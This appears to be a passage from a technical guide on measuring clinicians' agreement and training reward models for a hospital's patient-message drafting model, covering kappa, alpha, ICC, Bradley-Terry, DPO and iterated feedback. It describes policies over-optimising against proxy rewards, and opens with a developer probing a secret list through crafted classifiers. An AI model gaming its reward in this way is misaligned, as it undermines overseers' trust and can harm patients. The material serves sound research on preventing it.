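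Even the totals can leak information if the developer may test as often as it likes. A dishonest developer could submit a classifier that flags only requests mentioning one piece of equipment. If the total is 7 instead of 0, the developer learns that the equipment appears in the specialists' secret list. The specialists should therefore limit the number of tests, round the totals, and refuse to test a classifier that looks designed to probe their list.

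The hospital could share its clinicians' knowledge in the same way. After the privacy check, another hospital could take the 48 rubrics and invent its own messages from patients on blood thinners who ask about painkillers, so it would never need to see Maria's message. A model trained this way might still do badly on real messages, so the first hospital's clinicians could test it on their own patients' messages and report how many of its drafts were unsafe.

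## Measuring whether experts agree, and acting on disagreement

After the clinicians finish judging, the hospital needs to know how much the verdicts depend on which clinician gave them. Three clinicians judged the same pair of drafts for each of 300 messages. Suppose all three picked the same draft for 210 messages and split two to one on the other 90. The hospital has to decide whether that is good agreement, work out why the clinicians split on the 90, and choose what to train the model on.

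### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two experts give the same verdict. Three clinicians form three pairs, so 300 messages give 900 comparisons. The clinicians agree in 720 of these, or 80%. Each unanimous message adds three agreements to that count, and each split message adds one.

That looks better than it is, because two clinicians who chose drafts by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this:

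κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If experts agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa (κ) is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters more when one verdict is rare. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 drafts and each marks 10 as unsafe:

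| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: safe | 82 | 8 |
| Clinician A: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

The two clinicians agreed on 84 of the 100 drafts. But two people who each marked 90% of drafts safe at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The clinicians flagged 18 drafts between them, and both flagged only two of those.

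Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge's choices between two therapy chatbots with the majority view of a group of clinicians. With ties excluded, the judge matched the clinicians on 70.3% of questions, yet kappa was zero because the judge had picked the same chatbot every time. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance predicts, and a rater who always gives the same answer can't exceed that level. The hospital should report the counts behind any kappa.

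Cohen's kappa doesn't suit the hospital's 300 messages well, because the clinicians took turns rating them. Twelve clinicians form 66 possible pairs, and each pair shares only about 14 messages. Krippendorff's alpha combines all the pairs in one measure. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A negative alpha means the raters disagree more than chance would predict. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a large disagreement as worse than a small one, such as when one clinician calls a draft "much better" and another calls it "much worse". For the hospital's simple choices, alpha is about 0.60, the same as kappa.

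For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the drafts. If the ICC is 0.27, about 27% of the variation comes from the drafts and the rest from the raters and from error. The ICC can be calculated for a single rater's scores or for the average of several raters' scores.

| Statistic | Suitable for | Main weakness |
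|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look at any set of verdicts | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, the same items, categories | Can be very low when one verdict dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, gaps in the data, categories or scales | Also sensitive to lopsided verdicts |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, one rater or a panel | Low when all the items are of similar quality |

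### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree about AI replies to people with mental health problems. They invented messages about conditions from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models produced 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scoring rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model wrote it.

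| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, so a single psychiatrist's scores had poor reliability on every factor, with the lowest ICCs on the factors closest to safety.

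The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some topics than others. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the psychiatrists' scores for each reply typically lay from the average score for that reply. The figure was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although the figure for hallucinations in their table is slightly higher, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most contested replies did concern suicide or self-harm. The differences between topics are modest on a five-point scale, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was probably not due to chance (p = 0.022).

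Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of what makes a good reply. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone and mostly passed those that couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C cared most about cultural context and was the strictest overall.

The experts' scores for boundaries show the effect most clearly. Expert C wanted each reply to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4.

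Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration wouldn't resolve such disagreements. That is plausible for the question of what an AI should have to disclose, but their rubric probably made the disagreement worse. It defined a score of 2 as having no disclaimer *and* overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, so a reply with no disclaimer and no diagnosis didn't clearly fit any score. If the researchers had asked separately whether the reply disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it made a diagnosis, the psychiatrists might well have agreed on both answers and still disagreed about how much each should count.

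The paper's discussion of the harm scores also contradicts the rubric. A score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the discussion treats high scores as more harmful and concludes that Expert C saw the most danger, when by the rubric C saw the least. If C used the scale correctly, C was strict about quality but lenient about harm, and the paper is wrong to describe C as consistently strict. If C used the scale backwards, that description could be right, but some of the low agreement on harm would come from C's misreading of the scale.

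Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur among experts, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### Why another group agreed much more

Clinicians can agree on judgements about suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations in rotation, with three rating each one. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. The closest equivalent in Jafari and colleagues' study, alpha across all factors, was 0.147.

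The most important difference was probably what the clinicians had to judge. VERA-MH has five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirms the risk and whether it guides the user to human care. The clinicians rated each one as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to do harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. They used a form with 30 specific items to reach the rating, and the worst behaviour they found decided it. Two clinicians can agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4.

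Other differences also favoured VERA-MH:

- Its clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, while the psychiatrists read isolated replies and had to imagine who would receive them.
- The chatbots' behaviour varied widely. About 31% of ratings were best practice and 24% were high potential for harm. Most of the psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.5 and 4.8, which left less real variation for them to agree about.
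- Bentley and colleagues trained their clinicians, checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave general feedback.
- All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared policies and culture may have inflated agreement.

The "not relevant" category could also have raised agreement, because a conversation with no sign of risk automatically received that rating on several dimensions. But when Bentley and colleagues removed those automatic ratings or accounted for the severity of disagreements, alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81. No one has tested the other differences one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

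Even this group sometimes disagreed sharply. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. When two clinicians differed, the most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm. Because a single item could decide the rating, overlooking one sentence could move it from one extreme to the other.

The high alpha doesn't show that the rubric's standards are right, either. Clinicians may agree that a chatbot didn't provide a crisis line but disagree about whether it should have. VERA-MH's developers settled such questions when they wrote the rubric, after consulting clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

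### When averaging helps

If three clinicians judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84.4% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%. With five such clinicians, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Scores behave in a similar way. If one rater's ICC is r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the ICC for the average of k raters:

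ICC for k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Jafari and colleagues' overall ICC of 0.269 for one psychiatrist rises to 0.525 for three.

Averaging ratings from a much larger panel can give considerably more reliable scores. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. Each session received eight to ten ratings on each of five scales. On four scales, the ICC was 0.20–0.26 for a single expert and 0.79–0.84 for the panel average. On the fifth, for how the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, the ICC was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for the panel average. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the experts had little behaviour to judge on that scale.

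Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the panel figures describe an incomplete set of ratings and don't directly measure the reliability of each session's average. The figures are close to what the formula gives for all 15 experts. For nine experts, the typical number per session, it gives about 0.69 to 0.76 on the first four scales, which is still far higher than for a single expert. They also don't treat the average as an error-free standard, partly because they didn't train the experts to apply the scales in the same way.

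A high ICC for a panel means that a similar panel would probably produce similar averages, not that those averages are correct. Experts who all learned the same outdated guideline will repeat the same mistake however many of them vote. Combining judgements can even do harm on difficult cases. If three clinicians judge independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

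Averaging also fails when the experts hold different standards. Suppose that eight of the hospital's clinicians think every reply about medication should tell the patient to phone the clinic. The other four think this wastes time and worries patients, and want the instruction included only when there is a warning sign. If the hospital picks three clinicians at random for each message, the larger group will hold the majority on 76% of panels and the smaller group on 24%. A model trained on the panels' verdicts would receive conflicting verdicts on similar messages, depending on which clinicians were picked.

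A bigger panel would side with the larger group of experts more consistently, but that only shows which view is more popular. Averaging scores can hide disagreement. If one clinician gives a reply a 5 and another gives it a 1, the average is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone considers mediocre.

### What to do with disagreement

The right response depends on what caused the disagreement:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
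|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidance | Clinicians read an instruction differently | They may apply a rule that some of them think is wrong |
| Adjudication | Someone missed a fact | The more senior or persistent person may simply win |
| Weighting by accuracy | Some clinicians make more mistakes, and the hospital can measure this | A minority view looks like poor accuracy |
| Dropping a dimension | Nobody can judge it consistently and the model can do without it | The dimension may be the one that protects patients |
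| Keeping all the votes | Several reasonable views exist | Requires several verdicts per message |
| Separate rewards | Criteria conflict, or different uses need different priorities | Someone still has to set the weights |

Jafari and colleagues argue against adjudication because it assumes that discussion can reveal a correct answer, and because long discussion can produce conformity. Both points are fair for disputes about what an AI should disclose, though the researchers didn't try adjudication. The objection doesn't apply when the patient's record contains the answer. If one clinician overlooked the fall in kidney function, a colleague can point it out.

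Weighting votes is useful when one expert is clearly better than the others. Suppose three clinicians judge independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best clinician alone. Under a standard rule, each clinician's vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. The best clinician then gets 2.20 and the others 0.85 each, so she outvotes them even when they agree with each other.

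Estimating p is difficult because the hospital has only five known-answer items per clinician, and someone who is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. The hospital could instead estimate each clinician's accuracy from how often she agrees with the majority, but the four clinicians who want fewer instructions to phone the clinic would then look inaccurate and lose influence because of their opinion.

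*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) started with 11 skills from an established scale for assessing cognitive behavioural therapists to train a therapy chatbot. Two trained practitioners both scored a fifth of the 116 test dialogues, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery to 0.72 for pacing. Huang and colleagues left guided discovery and the application of therapy techniques (0.35) out of the reward because agreement on them was low. The reward was an LLM judge's scores on the other nine skills, minus a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

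In blinded ratings by the practitioners, the chatbot's average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1 after training. Huang and colleagues report that it also improved on the two skills they had left out of the reward, so dropping them did no obvious harm here. The cut-off was fairly arbitrary, though. Interpersonal effectiveness stayed in the reward with an alpha of 0.37, and about 23 dialogues are too few to distinguish that reliably from 0.35.

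Applying the same rule to the psychiatrists' ratings would be dangerous. Their three least reliable factors were boundaries, likelihood of harm and severity of harm, so dropping these would remove safety from the reward first. The hospital should split an unreliable safety question into smaller ones, or ask more clinicians, before considering whether to drop it.

Keeping all the votes preserves a two-to-one split instead of recording only the majority verdict. A reward model can then learn that clinicians often disagree on this kind of message, and the hospital can send similar messages to a person. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review. They also suggest asking experts to declare their approach before they start, so that developers can see which views the ratings represent. The hospital can record disagreement only for the 300 messages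 that three clinicians judged, because the other 1,500 have one verdict each.

A developer can also train a separate reward for each criterion and combine them later. Beikzadeh and colleagues did this for therapy chatbots, using preferences from GPT-5, which played patients based on survey responses. A chatbot trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but 47.8% on safety. One trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. These results show how much the choice of weights can matter, but not how experts would resolve the conflict between the two criteria, because GPT-5 judged the comparisons.

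The same approach could give each group of clinicians its own reward model. But if everyone judges equally often, the hospital's smaller group of four supplies only 800 of the 2,400 choices, and its reward model would be less accurate. Separate criteria are more practical because every clinician's verdicts can contribute to each criterion.

### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital should find out why its clinicians disagree before it changes any labels:

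1. It checks whether the clinicians agree with themselves. They judged 120 repeated items between them. If they reversed their verdicts on 24, they agree with themselves 80% of the time, no more than with each other, and the splits may be mostly noise. If they reversed only six, the splits need another explanation.
2. It calculates raw agreement and alpha separately for which draft is better and for whether a draft is unsafe. With 300 messages, an alpha of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.07. For a group of 30 messages, such as those about painkillers, the margin is about 0.22, so the hospital shouldn't read much into differences between small groups.
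3. A clinician reads the 90 splits and any comments, starting with those in which someone called a draft unsafe. At ten minutes each, this takes 15 of the 22 hours for second reviews and appeals. She records whether the likely cause was a missed fact, unclear guidance, a lack of specialist knowledge or a different standard.
4. For a missed fact, the clinicians look at the record again and correct the verdict. For unclear guidance, the hospital rewrites the instruction. If specialist knowledge was missing, it sends the message to the right specialist. It refers different standards to the people who can settle them.
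5. Three clinicians judge some new pairs under the revised guidance. Using the old pairs would mainly test whether they remember the discussion.
6. The hospital keeps the individual votes on anything that remains contested. If the dispute concerns safety, it doesn't let the model answer that kind of message without a clinician's review.

The hospital shouldn't treat any single alpha as a pass mark. Bentley and colleagues required 0.70, while Jafari and colleagues cite 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions. The hospital's 0.60 falls short of both, but those thresholds come from research that uses ratings to reach conclusions, whereas a reward model can learn from many imperfect choices. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark agreed 70.8% of the time on a measure where random choices score 50%, equivalent to about 0.42 under the kappa formula. An alpha of 0.60 is probably good enough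 for learning which draft is better. An alpha of 0.11 wouldn't be good enough for learning which drafts are unsafe, even with 84% raw agreement.

### Who should settle a dispute about values

The clinicians can estimate how many more serious problems they would catch if every reply told the patient to phone the clinic. But someone also has to decide whether catching those problems justifies the added worry, delay and staff time, and medical training doesn't give clinicians special authority over that decision.

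The committee responsible for the quality of the hospital's care should make the decision, and its members should include patients and the staff who answer the phones. Jafari and colleagues point out that psychiatrists are only one group with relevant knowledge, and that patients, carers and community health workers may have different standards. They also note that strict rules can alienate people who have little other access to care, while permissive ones can fail people in a crisis. The committee should therefore ask whom each option could harm.

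Patients shouldn't decide alone either. Of the 335 people with recent mental health disorders whom Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed, 62.7% rated empathy as their highest priority. The researchers didn't ask about safety in the survey, but added it to the training themselves. The committee can decide how to balance warmth against caution, but it can't vote on factual questions, such as whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, or approve a rule that would require clinicians to break their professional duties.

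The committee should settle the matter, rather than whichever clinician casts the third vote or the people training the model, who might choose a weight because it makes training work better. It should record its decision, its reasons, any dissent and a review date. If it decides that replies should mention phoning only when there is a warning sign, the hospital can use the provenance records to find verdicts made under the old guidance and ask clinicians to judge the affected pairs again.

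## Training reward models on comparisons and written comments

The hospital now has 2,400 verdicts on pairs of drafts and knows roughly how reliable they are. To train a reward model, it has to turn these verdicts into scores for single drafts. Most developers do this with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each draft has a hidden strength, p, which is always positive. The chance that a judge prefers draft A to draft B is A's share of their combined strength:

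P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the judge picks A three times out of four. Reward models output scores that can be negative, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same result as scores of 102 and 101.

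Suppose the reward model gives 2 to the draft that warns against ibuprofen and 1 to the draft that allows it. The difference is 1, so the model puts the chance that a clinician prefers the warning at 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clinician's choice. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if she chose the warning, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if she chose the other draft. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. A pair has more effect when the model was more wrong, because its contribution to the adjustment is proportional to 0.27 if the clinician chose the warning and 0.73 if she didn't.

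Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Lambert notes that they usually train on each pair only once, to avoid overfitting. Overfitting is a risk because, when all three clinicians prefer the same draft, the loss on that pair keeps falling however far apart the scores move. If the clinicians split two to one, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.69, where the predicted probability is two thirds. Keeping all the votes therefore makes the reward model less confident about contested pairs.

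The hospital's 300 triple-judged messages would have more influence than their number warrants, because they are a sixth of the 1,800 messages but supply 900 of the 2,400 choices. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT, where people ranked four to nine outputs per prompt and each ranking produced up to 36 overlapping pairs. According to Lambert, OpenAI averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so that each prompt counted once. The hospital could do the same by giving each vote on a triple-judged message a weight of one third.

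The hospital could also use the clinicians' "much better" verdicts. When training Llama 2's reward models, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before calculating the loss, which pushed clear winners further ahead. With a margin of 1, the loss on the ibuprofen pair would be 0.69 instead of 0.31. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefits were diminishing, so the hospital can probably do without it.

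Before using the reward model, the hospital should test it on about 200 messages that it kept out of training. If the model picks the clinician's choice for 75% of them, the margin of error is about six points. Even a model that always sided with the majority on the triple-judged messages would match only 810 of the 900 individual votes, or 90%, so perfect accuracy isn't a sensible target. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lambert calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the reward model to predict choices when they want a better policy.

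The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent circular preferences. A clinician might prefer A to B because A is safer, B to C because B is kinder, and C to A because C is shorter, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It starts from the same goal as ordinary reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus β × KL, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For any given reward, mathematicians can write down the policy that achieves this. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each draft by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

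r(draft) = β × ln(policy's probability of the draft / reference model's probability of it) + a constant for the message

The constant is the same for both drafts of a message, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference goes directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO then adjusts the policy itself to reduce the loss, which makes the preferred draft more likely relative to the rejected one.

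Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred draft has 200 tokens. If training makes each of those tokens about 5% more likely and doesn't change the rejected draft's probability, the whole preferred draft becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The natural logarithm of 17,000 is about 9.7, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a score difference of just under 1. So the policy implies a 73% chance that the clinician prefers the warning, the same figure as before.

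DPO is simpler to run, and a hospital with one or two engineers might reasonably try it first. But it learns only from the stored pairs, whereas a reward model can score thousands of new drafts. When the hospital replaces its policy next year, it can rerun DPO on the old pairs, but these contain the old policy's drafts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that such methods can in theory reach the best policy from any data, but in practice their results vary with the gap between the model in training and the stored answers. In some of its experiments, the model wrote fresh answers before training, and an existing reward model chose the winners. This closes the gap but requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

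The hospital can recover scores from a DPO-trained policy by comparing the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. It would have to keep both models, and the scores would still be based on the same earlier drafts.

### Why a stored signal goes stale

A policy can over-optimise against a reward model. Suppose few drafts in the first week mention any dangers, so a draft with more warnings is usually better, and the reward model learns to reward warnings. The policy then learns to add them. By the sixth week, each draft contains nine warnings and the reward model scores the drafts higher than ever, but the clinicians think patients will stop reading.

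*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of first-week drafts wouldn't generally solve this problem. No reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so training finds a compromise that works best on the drafts it sees most often. Once the policy changes, a different compromise would be better.

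Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same judgements but give more weight to pairs that the current policy might still write. A pair's weight is the current policy's probability of writing both drafts divided by the original policy's. If the current policy is four times as likely as the original policy to write the preferred draft and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the current policy has almost stopped writing the draft that allows ibuprofen, the weight is close to zero.

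The weights can become extreme, because small changes per token multiply over a long draft. A pair with a weight of 17,000 would dominate all the others. A standard fix is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1; a power of 0.1 turns 17,000 into about 2.7. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed standard RLHF and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts an old reward model to the current policy's answers as training proceeds. The policy improved faster in its test, which measured whether a model correctly complied with or refused requests.

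These methods appeal to the hospital because they need no more of the clinicians' time, but they can only reuse judgements the clinicians have already made. If no stored pair contains a draft with too many warnings, no set of weights will teach the reward model that nine warnings are too many, so somebody has to look at the new drafts.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeatedly collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. They trained a small policy over four rounds. In each round, a large reward model, standing in for human labellers, judged new answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from those judgements. With only one round, the policy's true score eventually fell below zero as it moved further from its starting point. Collecting new judgements each round largely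 prevented this, although some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round and most methods gained little after the third.

Two of the choices they tested matter to the hospital. Training the reward model on all the judgements from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original version each round was safer than continuing from the latest one, because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. A restart takes computing time but no expert time. The models in this study were tiny by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), and the simulated judgements did not include the effects of fatigue or disagreement between labellers.

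### Stopping to ask the expert again

Wolf and colleagues renewed bare comparisons. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written comments could make each consultation with an expert go further. Their basic cycle has four steps:

1. Train the policy against a proxy, a language model that grades in the expert's place.
2. Stop when the expert's own ratings begin to fall, or after a fixed number of training steps.
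3. Collect the expert's comments on what the policy writes now.
4. Use them to update the proxy, then continue training.

The experiments used two tasks that no program can grade. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The proxy started from the same model as the policy, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

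To see how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on up to roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They call this the performance gap and report what share of it each cheaper method recovered. For stories, recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
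|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's comments, lighter settings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with up to 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's comments, heaviest setting | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

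The prompt-based updates changed the proxy's instructions. A strong model read ten pieces, along with the expert's and the proxy's gradings, and wrote a rubric meant to bring the proxy's gradings closer to the expert's. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 such rubrics at a time and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new pieces, and training paused if the expert's average score had dropped significantly.

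This recovered something for stories, nearly all of it in the first round. For research plans, it was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged and stopping in time, which recovered 39%. Giving the proxy a few complete gradings as examples also mostly failed, though examples chosen separately for each story prompt recovered about 35%. Better instructions may not improve a grader much if it already judges fairly well.

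Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's weights, worked much better. The proxy first learned to reproduce a large batch of the expert's critiques, then received another batch at each renewal. For stories, the heaviest setting used 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 per renewal, and the lightest used 3,000 and 1,500. Training became unstable in the later rounds of the lighter story runs, which seems to be the main reason they stopped at 80%.

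For stories, the later proxies could also be reused. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each round of fine-tuning to train the original policy from scratch. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had been trained only on the original policy's stories, didn't. So it helps to train a proxy on what policies produce after some training, even when the next policy starts from the beginning. This fits Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart.

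### Why comments made a sturdier reward

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as in the heaviest setting. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the proxy's scores agree with the expert's again, but only briefly. The proxies trained on full critiques resisted over-optimisation for much longer.

A likely reason is that many explanations can fit the same scores. If the expert gives one story 71 and another 58, the difference could lie in the plot, the dialogue or the length. If the proxy learns a wrong explanation, the policy will learn to exploit it. A critique that mentions a confusing ending rules out many of these explanations. Likewise, the bare verdict on the ibuprofen drafts fits both "longer drafts are better" and "people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen".

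In another test, a proxy that learned from the expert's comments alone did as well as proxies that had seen both comments and scores. This is useful because human experts often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a draft than to score it.

The comparison doesn't prove that the comments alone made the difference. The scores-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, and that reasoning might have made them harder to fool regardless of what they had learned from. Ye and Benton also didn't test a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs, so their results don't show how the hospital's 2,400 choices would compare with the same number of comments.

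The study's biggest limitation is that its expert was a stronger language model. Opus's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but it is still one judge with one set of standards. The hospital has 12 judges, who split on 90 of 300 messages. Clinicians are also likely to write two-sentence comments rather than full reports. The study covers two tasks and two policies, with only one or two runs per method, even though repeated runs could over-optimise at quite different points. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty in the story runs, which may have made over-optimisation happen sooner than it would with one.

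Even if the results carried over perfectly, the hospital wouldn't have enough expert time to reproduce them. The lightest fine-tuning setting used 3,000 expert critiques before training began and 1,500 more at each renewal. At 15 minutes per comment, the first batch would take 750 hours and each renewal would take another 375. The hospital has 600 hours in total and plans to collect 560 comments. The prompt-based method doesn't help much, because it used about 3,000 expert samples for stories, most of them to detect over-optimisation and choose between rubrics.

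Fine-tuning a proxy on 560 comments could make it worse. In the story task, training on a small number of critiques made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before any training, and only larger sets reversed this. The hospital should therefore train an ordinary reward model on its comparisons and use the comments to write better rubrics. It can still copy Ye and Benton's practice of stopping to look at new drafts and update the reward.

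### Do reward models work on later models and new questions?

The hospital will want to use its reward model on next year's policy too. The most direct evidence on whether this will work comes from *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025). They trained language models as judges to pick the correct one of two answers. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones. A judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

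On olympiad-style maths problems, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the judge and its training. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, the drop was at most 1.8 points. Training on the newer answers instead always helped, by 0.3 to 7.6 points in maths. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to its largest judge trained with DPO, but its results table lists a gain of about 4.4 for that judge and 7.6 for a smaller one.) Judges trained on newer answers also remained about as good at judging the older ones.

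New questions lowered the judges' scores more than answers from new models did. The largest judge trained with DPO on newer answers scored 79.1% on new answers to maths problems from its training set, but 69.7% on problems outside that set, although both groups of problems came from the same collection. The hospital's reward model may therefore judge a new model's replies about painkillers more accurately than the current model's replies about a complaint that no training message mentioned.

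Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old judge with newer answers instead of training a new one from scratch. On newer answers to unseen maths problems, their largest judge scored 65.4% before the update and 66.1% after it, while a judge trained from scratch on the newer answers scored 69.7%. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that updating largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, though the update was fairly short and a longer one might have done better. Retraining a reward model on 3,000 pairs is cheap, so the hospital has little reason to update an old one instead.

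This evidence concerns questions with a correct answer, and clinicians' preferences about tone or caution could transfer better or worse. Wolf and colleagues' work on chat instructions and Ye and Benton's work on stories don't show which. A reward model trained on replies to patients needs to be tested on discharge summaries before anyone uses it for them.

### A schedule for the hospital

The plan already sets aside 60 hours for 600 choices between drafts from later in training. The hospital should also reserve 160 of its 560 comments, or another 40 hours, for those drafts, bringing the total to 100 hours, a sixth of the budget. If the pilot shows that choices take less than six minutes each, the time saved should also go to later drafts, because another hundred verdicts on first-week drafts would probably add less.

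The 200 messages that the clinicians haven't yet seen can then support three checks:

| When | Clinicians' work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,400 choices and 400 comments on first-week drafts | 340 |
| End of run 1, after about 100 steps | 50 messages, three clinicians each, plus 50 comments | 27.5 |
| End of run 2 | 50 more messages, three clinicians each, plus 50 comments | 27.5 |
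| End of run 3 | The last 100 messages, three clinicians each, plus 60 comments | 45 |

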